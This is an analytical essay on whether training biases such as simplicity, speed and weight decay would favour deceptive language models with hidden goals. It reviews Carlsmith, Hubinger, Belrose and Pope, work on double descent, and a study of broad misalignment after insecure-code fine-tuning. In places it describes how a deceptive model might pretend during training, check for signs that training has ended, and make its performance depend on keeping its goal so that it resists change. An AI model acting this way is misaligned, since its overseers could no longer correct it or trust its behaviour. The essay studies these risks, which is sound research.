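A small difference could still add up over a long training run, because the effect of a constant pull on a weight grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of random variation between steps grows in proportion to the square root of that number. If the pull is a thousandth of the typical random change per step, the two effects become equal after about a million steps. Whether a small preference for simpler goals has any effect therefore depends on its size and the length of training.

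A model might also resist the drift deliberately by arranging its workings so that any change to its goal makes it perform worse. For example, it could check on each run whether its goal is still paperclips, and perform badly if it isn't. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman, because gradient descent could remove the check.

Carlsmith points out an awkward consequence of the simplicity argument for deception. If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the path training takes doesn't matter, then hidden goals should be the simplest goals possible, whatever the model was trained to do. An agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and most people who worry about deceptive models expect a hidden goal to have some connection with training, such as wanting gold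 for ever. One could reply that concepts which matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but the intended goal matters in training more than almost anything else, so it would be easier to turn into a goal too.

### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting deceptive models is based on the number of possible goals instead of their length. Only a few goals would make a model behave well for honest reasons, while almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to pretend, so training should usually produce a deceptive model.

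*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), parodies this reasoning. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions agree with all the examples. Practically all of them give wrong answers everywhere else. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new pairs, yet networks trained on this task do generalise. They do so even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks that did well on the training data but no better than chance on other data.

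They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally probable if nothing is known to favour any of them. Its result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Deception has a probability of a half if the outcomes are "deceptive" and "honest", but is nearly certain if they are individual goals.

One reply to the parody is that it should count the models that satisfy each specification. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so more models satisfy it. This is the volume argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues, applied to goals. "The goal is", with the rest left blank, is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever fills the blank becomes the goal. An overfitted adder needs a longer specification than one that generalises, because it has to fix the answer to every pair of numbers separately. Adders that generalise are therefore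 more numerous, contrary to the parody.

The reply preserves the principle of counting, but what has to be counted is now the number of weight settings that produce each kind of model. A list of possible goals is little guide to that number. A deceptive model must also be able to plan, recognise that it is in training and keep up a pretence, and these abilities fix many weights. Defenders of the counting argument answer that any sufficiently capable model will have these abilities anyway. That may be true, but the comparison then depends on the remaining weights, and nobody has counted their possible settings. Belrose and Pope seem right that the variety of possible goals is not evidence by itself.

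Carlsmith has doubts about the strict version of the argument. Training might favour one kind of model as a whole, however many models of other kinds there are, just as someone whose favourite food is Mexican would hardly care that the town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one. A large numerical advantage could also be easy to overcome. If there are 2^100 deceptive goals for each honest one, and each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to make up the difference, and large training runs can have more than a million.

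Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up deceptive, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope reply that people once made the same argument about overfitting. Overall, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would end up deceptive if developers trained it by standard methods and it pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation and was somewhat more capable than a human.

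Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have a separate place for a goal. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. One could call "avoid lawsuits" the system's inner objective. But if it considered more and more plans, it would probably find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre endlessly and never operating, rather than start plotting against lawyers. In their view, a network learns many habits for different situations, and "goal" is a name that observers give to the pattern.

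If they are right, Hubinger's sum has no separate term for the objective, and the simplicity argument for deception loses its basis. So does the drift argument, which needs a goal that can change while everything else stays the same. But a hidden goal would then be less protected from training in general. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades to donate her wages, while a machine keeps adjusting her brain to make her better at the job. She would probably come to care less about the animals in front of her, because the habits that make her good at the work are not separate from her values.

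### The size of the simplicity advantage

Carlsmith makes two estimates of how much a deceptive model would save if it could have a simpler goal. The first is for a language model with a trillion weights. If the model devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million weights, so leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the network. But a deceptive model needs the concept of honesty in order to pretend to be honest, so it would save only the extra weights needed to use that concept as a goal.

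Carlsmith's second estimate counts only the bits needed to pick out a goal from the concepts the model already has. He treats those concepts as entries in a numbered list. If the list has 2^50 entries, which is surely more than enough, 50 bits can pick out any of them. A deceptive model could use a goal near the top of the list, which needs hardly any bits, and so save about 50. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

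Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training selects. Under a pure description-length prior, where each extra bit halves a model's probability, only the difference between two models matters, and the size of the network is irrelevant. A difference of 10 bits means odds of 2^10 to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. The table compares this with the share of a trillion-weight network that the same number of bits would take up:

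| Advantage of the deceptive model | Odds under a pure description-length prior | Share of the network at one weight per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 1,000 to 1 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 50 bits | About 10^15 to 1 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 10,000 bits | About 10^3,010 to 1 | 1 in 100 million |

Hubinger is referring to the middle column when he says that developers are some number of bits "underwater". If the number is 10, he thinks a fairly modest change to training could make up the difference. If it is 10,000, they may have to redesign training completely. He doesn't claim to know which is closer. Carlsmith is referring to the last column. He finds it most convincing that training would favour simplicity because a simpler goal frees weights for other work and so improves performance. Freeing a few dozen weights out of a trillion would barely improve it.

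The odds in the middle column apply only if both models fit the data equally well. In the two-part code, 10 bits spread over a trillion training examples is a hundred-billionth of a bit per example. If honesty improved the model's predictions by more than that on average, it would cancel the advantage, as would any other opposing effect of that size. The effect is similarly small under weight decay, where ten weights in a network of a billion similar-sized weights account for a hundred-millionth of the penalty. At that scale, the random order of the training examples could easily have more influence than the length of the goal.

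Valle Pérez and colleagues found that training small networks produced functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights, which lends some support to the middle column. But those functions gave different answers on inputs that the researchers could test, whereas two models with different hidden goals give the same answers throughout training and may differ in a tiny fraction of their weights.

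If noise outweighs differences of this size, simplicity gives little reason to expect a hidden goal to form, and equally little reason to expect regularisation to remove one that formed for another reason, such as the model picking up a proxy early in training.

### Adding a preference for speed

Regularisation may penalise the extra reasoning that deception requires more than it penalises the goal itself. Carlsmith says a deceptive model has to decide to do well in training and check whether the time has come to stop pretending, and some models would also undermine the designers' work in the meantime. He thinks the decision is probably easy. The checking could be harder, because the designers can set traps, and a model that falls for one gives itself away. Undermining the work would be harder still, since the model would have to avoid getting caught.

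For a rough comparison, he considers a network that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the decision alone takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of that total. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights by his more generous estimate. He therefore expects the loss of speed to outweigh the gain in simplicity, although a percentage of computation and a percentage of weights may not matter equally. He adds that noise could outweigh either effect. The loss of speed is smaller if the network can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or if it has a memory and needs to decide only once.

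*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post from 2022, makes the case in more detail by comparing three designs:

| Design | What it stores | What it does on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A close stand-in for the intended goal | Pursues it |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Works out that it is in training and what training rewards, then does that |
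| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test of whether it is still in training | Runs the test, then pursues the goal that applies |

The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so neither a simplicity bias nor a speed bias would favour it. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but slower, so whether training favours it depends on the penalty for each extra step relative to each extra bit. If it is 50 bits shorter and needs 10 more steps per run, training favours the honest design whenever the penalty for one step is greater than the penalty for 5 bits.

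The post argues that the exchange rate probably favours honesty, because storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than repeatedly rediscovering it. A model that searches for the fact has to consider several wrong answers on every run, while storing it takes the same number of bits however often the model uses it. The post presents this as an intuition and invites others to measure the rate, which should be possible with existing models.

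Ordinary training doesn't directly penalise computation. A standard network runs all its layers for every input, so gradient descent doesn't reward it for finishing early. The post therefore suggests that developers limit computation themselves. They would start with very little computation per action, train the model, and allow slightly more only if it cannot do the task. Any deceptive model has to compute the honest behaviour as well as its own plans, so an honest model should be the first to fit within the limit. Hubinger discusses a milder version that rewards short reasoning on each input separately. He expects it to prevent deception on easy inputs, but not on those that need long reasoning anyway.

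Belrose and Pope give two further reasons to think that the biases of real networks disfavour deception. The first is that deep networks behave rather like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The second is that networks are biased towards functions for which small changes in input produce small changes in output, while a deceptive model has to change its behaviour completely on a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. The second reason seems weaker, because language models already respond correctly to the single word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a page. A general bias towards smooth functions therefore does not prevent useful sharp changes.

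The speed argument has three limits. It is weaker if a model can carry memories from one task to the next, because the model can then reuse one piece of deceptive reasoning across thousands of tasks. It also assumes low path dependence, since a bias towards faster solutions might not remove a hidden goal that the model acquired early. Finally, it offers no protection against an ordinary proxy goal, since an agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin is both simple and fast.

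## Where the analogy fails for large models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on the same examples many times. Large language models have billions of weights, usually see each text about once, and then go through further stages of training. Any of these differences could undermine premise 4, the claim that what holds for small regularised networks also holds for large models.

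### Double descent

Textbook statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model gets larger, because small models miss the pattern in the data and large ones overfit. If so, someone who wanted a simple solution would choose the smallest network that fits the training data.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the smallest model that fits all the training data can be the worst choice. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits. Each model combined random wave-like features of the image, and they trained only the weight on each feature. As they added features, test error fell and then rose, as expected, until the model had 10,000 features. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the model could first fit every training example, but it could not classify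 new digits. With still more features, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum. This pattern is the double descent that Dherin and colleagues saw in wider networks.

An example with a single training point shows why models perform so badly at the threshold. Suppose the label is 1 and a linear model has one feature, which is 0.1 in the training example. The only perfect fit is a weight of 10, so the model outputs 10 for a new example in which the feature is 1. With a second feature, which is 1 in the training example, many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about (0.1, 0.99). Its sum of squares is about 1, compared with 100 for the one-feature model. Gradient descent from zero weights finds this pair without a penalty on large weights.

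Belkin and colleagues saw the same thing when they fitted curves to ten points. The norm of the weights (the square root of their summed squares, here scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and in transformers trained to translate. They argue that effectively only one solution fits the training data at the threshold, and making it fit even slightly wrong labels exactly ruins its predictions on other data. A larger network has many perfect fits, including some that fit the wrong labels with little harm to other predictions. The peak in test error was highest when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples, though it sometimes appeared without this.

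The threshold also depends on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise to a peak and fall again during training. More data moves the peak towards larger networks. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 examples therefore gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000.

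The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of the complexity of what a network has learned. Other measures, such as geometric complexity, follow the test error more closely. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that sensitivity to small changes in the input peaked at the threshold and then fell rapidly as networks grew. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on test inputs, and this number also fell beyond the threshold. Wilson adds that a larger trained network can take up less memory than a smaller one once both are compressed.

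So premise 1 may hold more strongly for larger models if simplicity means smoothness or a short description. These experiments don't support premise 2, because they measured error on new examples from the training distribution. When Shah and colleagues tried networks of six sizes on data with one simple but unreliable feature, all six relied on it.

The double descent peak appears when a model with barely enough weights has to fit noisy data exactly. A penalty on the number of weights can avoid the peak if it allows some errors, so double descent doesn't imply that every such penalty is harmful. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the effect as occurring without early stopping or regularisation.

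Many language models are far below the threshold for fitting their training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues expect a perfect fit to require at least as many weights as the number of examples multiplied by the number of outputs. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or nearly 2,000 tokens per weight. Such a model has no large set of perfect fits for a simplicity bias to act on. There is also no complete account of double descent in nonlinear deep networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

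### Weight decay as a learning rate

Most modern networks contain normalisation steps, which rescale a group of values to a standard spread. Suppose a layer with weights W computes z = Wx, and the next step replaces each value zᵢ by

(zᵢ − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z).

Doubling every weight in W doubles z, its mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same. A squared penalty on W therefore can't favour one function over another, because whatever function the layer computes, shrinking W brings the penalty as close to zero as desired without changing that function.

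The size of W does affect how fast the layer learns. If W is half as large, a given change turns it twice as far in relative terms. The gradient also doubles, because the same small step now has twice the effect on the normalised output. A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the layer four times as much. In general, the relative change is proportional to

η / ‖W‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights. This is the effective learning rate. Weight decay raises it by keeping W small.

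Gradient steps counteract the weight decay. Changing the length of W doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W and each step makes W slightly longer. Eventually this growth balances the decay, and each step then rotates W by about √(2ηλ) radians, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians per step. Doubling λ has the same effect on this rate as doubling η.

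D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, 2023) found that the product ηλ also largely determined the test error of an image classifier trained on the same pictures many times. Some of their runs ended with the same training loss and the same norm but different test errors, so small weights alone could not explain the benefit. They argue that weight decay, combined with a large learning rate, keeps the training loss from falling to zero. Random variation between batches then continues to move the network, and the network tends to end up where small changes in the weights barely affect the outputs. This resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's preference for flat minima, although the penalty itself measures only the size of the weights.

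They then trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text for about one pass. Even without weight decay, the loss on new text was almost the same as on the training text, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss slightly. To find out why, they calculated the effective learning rate throughout a run with decay, then trained another model without decay on a schedule that reproduced it. (AdamW, the optimiser they used, takes steps whose size hardly depends on the gradient's, so the effective rate was η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖².) The two loss curves matched throughout.

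This worked only at 32-bit precision. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for language models, the model without weight decay broke down partway through training. Decay therefore helps keep training stable, which has little to do with simplicity.

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Their evidence is good for single-pass training, but the model was small and transformers are not completely insensitive to the scale of their weights. Matching loss curves also don't prove that two models learned the same solution.

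### One pass and many passes

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on 96 billion tokens in total, with and without weight decay. The models either saw 96 billion tokens once each or went through the same billion tokens 96 times. The experiments included both ordinary language models, which predict the next token, and diffusion language models, which fill in randomly hidden tokens.

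| Training text | Next-token model without decay | Diffusion model without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 96 billion tokens, once | Learned faster, with no harm to the result | Learned faster, with no harm to the result |
| 1 billion tokens, 96 times | Much worse on new text and benchmarks | Slightly worse |

The amount of computation was similar in both settings, so the difference comes from repetition. A next-token model trained on the same text 96 times can lower its loss by memorising it, as the networks did before grokking, and weight decay makes this harder. A diffusion model has to fill different gaps in the text on each pass, which already makes memorising less useful. The single-pass result differs slightly from that of D'Angelo and colleagues, who found a small benefit from weight decay, but neither experiment found that weight decay improved generalisation.

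*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for weight decay as a regulariser in language models. The researchers limited training to 200 million tokens but allowed unlimited computation. At the usual decay of 0.1, even with the best number of passes through the data, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse on new text than one with 600 million. They then tuned decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The best decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss.

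The theory of double descent predicts that, for simple models, the peak in test error disappears with the best regularisation penalty at each size. So the analogy with small regularised networks holds quite well for a large model that trains on repeated data.

Kim and colleagues did still better by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their outputs. Three 300-million-weight models together beat their estimate for a single regularised model of unlimited size. They cite a theory in which a single network tends to learn only one of several sufficient features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. If this explains their result, language models also ignore useful features. The best ensembles used less weight decay per model, which suggests that stronger weight decay can reduce useful variety.

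Repeating training data may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. But weight decay would not be the only way to prevent memorising. In experiments on a billion tokens, Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batches of 64 text sequences worked much better than batches of 512 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, lowering the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. This is probably because small batches make training noisier, which also limits overfitting.

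At the better batch size, the decay that worked best for a single pass also worked best for 20 passes. With large batches, cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass reduced the loss from 3.124 to 3.064. Sources of bias can thus partly replace one another, and a change in decay may greatly affect one training run and barely affect another.

### Effects that appear after fine-tuning

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) show that weight decay can change a language model in ways that its loss doesn't reveal. They trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights at different strengths of decay, then fine-tuned each one, meaning they trained it further on a narrower task. The tasks included mathematical and medical reasoning, common sense and avoiding harmful answers.

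In all the groups of models they tried, the decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was stronger than the usual 0.1. This was true even when 0.1 had given the lowest loss beforehand. The clearest example is a model with a billion weights that trained on 140 tokens per weight:

| Decay | Loss before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Worst of the three |
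| 0.3 | 2.621 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Better than at 0.1 |

Part of weight decay's effect in large models resembles the simplicity pressure in small networks, but it is weak at the usual setting. Attention, which determines how strongly each word affects the processing of another in a transformer, multiplies two weight matrices in a row. A squared penalty on both matrices acts like an absolute-value penalty on the strength of each independent pattern in their product, as it did for the two successive weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model, so it should remove weak patterns. At a decay of 1.0, the number of independent patterns in the product fell by about half, but at the default of 0.1, the product kept nearly as many as it could hold.

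Stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and new text. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which decay made a model forget individual benchmark questions it had seen in training. This forgetting can happen even in layers where normalisation cancels the effect of the weights' overall size. Decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, while gradient steps keep renewing the parts that lower the loss, so the other parts become relatively smaller.

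A hidden goal that produces good behaviour would not fade like this, because training would keep reinforcing it. The experiments also tested skills rather than goals. A model that adapts more easily to a useful task may adapt just as easily to a harmful one.

### The cost of a goal in a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many concepts, so a new goal may need little more than a link to one of them, as with hidden goals. Suppose that, in a network with random weights, a door detector takes 10,000 bits to specify and a redness detector takes 500. The proxy goal "reach something red" is then 9,500 bits shorter than the intended goal "reach a door". In a pretrained model that already contains both detectors, a link to either might take about 20 bits, so the difference between the goals almost disappears.

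That partly supports premise 2, since a crude proxy loses most of its advantage. But complicated harmful goals, such as revenge or fraud, also become easier to learn in the same way.

The starting model also affects which solution is closest. Take a linear model in which an intended feature and a spurious one both equal the label, so that any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Developers can penalise the squared distance from the starting weights instead of from zero. With the same data and the same penalty, the result depends on where training starts:

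| Starting weights (intended, spurious) | Nearest perfect fit | Output for a label of 1 when the spurious feature flips |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 |

The last two solutions are equally simple by any measure that treats the features alike, yet one generalises correctly and the other gets the sign wrong. A penalty on distance from the starting model preserves that model's tendencies unless the new data contradict them, which helps if the tendencies are good. Evidence about simplicity in networks trained from random weights is therefore of limited use for predicting the results of fine-tuning.

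Ordinary weight decay has little effect in a short fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a weight that nothing else affects shrinks by only 0.1%. Such a run usually leaves the model's weights close to their starting values, even without an explicit penalty on distance from them.

### Insecure code and limited updates

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether the fine-tuning method could be responsible.

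The fine-tuning method LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a separate correction to each of several weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension is its rank. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-2 correction has 20,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. A rank-50 correction has 500,000, or 2% of the matrix's total, and a rank-512 correction has about 20%. Rank therefore limits how complicated the change to the model can be.

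FAR.AI hypothesises that a small correction can't build a new skill specific to writing insecure code. It can more easily strengthen a malicious character that the model already learned to imitate from its training text, and such a character would write insecure code too. Broad misbehaviour should therefore be most common at intermediate ranks, because the correction should be too small to strengthen the character at very low ranks and large enough to build the specific skill at very high ranks.

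The researchers tried 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a model with 32 billion weights, with three random seeds for each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions were rare at the lowest ranks, most common around rank 50, and less common again at higher ranks. This is the predicted pattern, but there are several reasons to doubt the explanation:

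- Only about 2% of answers were misaligned. In 1,000 answers, that would be about 20, and chance alone would typically change the number by four or five.
- Most of the effect came from two questions, about making a wish and making money quickly. Some other questions showed different patterns.
- Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts that it should largely disappear.
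- The evaluation excluded incoherent answers. Models that had learned the coding task better more often answered in the form of code, which tended to count as incoherent. This could have hidden some misaligned answers at high ranks.
- Above rank 192, the researchers stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. They don't list this among their caveats, but it means that rank was not the only difference between the runs.

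They also could not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which would have needed too much memory. They found no broad misalignment when they trained the model on number sequences with sinister associations instead. The result is suggestive, but not good evidence that limited capacity causes broad misbehaviour.

If the hypothesis is right, it gives reason to doubt premise 2. "Be malicious" would be a smaller change to a pretrained model than "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally", just as "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English". A tighter limit on the update could then favour the broader, more harmful change. A looser limit would allow the narrow change but not guarantee it.

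### Room for specific solutions

A large network can also store solutions that would not fit in a small one. In the invented hospital example, the robust model took 400 bits and the environment-specific one took 2,400. A small network that can hold only 1,000 bits would keep the robust model however much data it was trained on, while a larger one could switch to the environment-specific model.

The large amount of training data makes such a switch more likely. Over 15 trillion tokens, a rule that takes 10,000 extra bits to describe saves more bits than it adds if it improves prediction by even a billionth of a bit per token. A preference for short descriptions that noticeably affects a small experiment could therefore be negligible here whenever two solutions differ even slightly in how well they predict.

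This calculation assumes that the network has spare capacity. A language model trained on far more tokens than it has weights can't store everything that would improve its predictions, so training favours compact solutions even without an explicit penalty. But it favours those that improve prediction most for the weights they use, so the model could learn a compact trick for recognising the source of a text as easily as a robust rule.

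Recent evidence on memorising is mixed. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image-generating models whose test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. The second fall lasts in image classifiers, but every sufficiently flexible image generator eventually went back to memorising. Wilson, however, cites evidence that larger language models are more strongly biased towards simple sequences than smaller ones. Extra capacity therefore makes memorising possible, but how much a model memorises depends on the task and the length of training.

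Neither result is directly about environment-specific rules. Researchers could test for them by extending Marty and colleagues' benchmark to models of several sizes, using text from many sources with a cue whose meaning depends on the source. If larger models needed less data to switch to using source and cue together, that would show that extra capacity makes such rules more likely.
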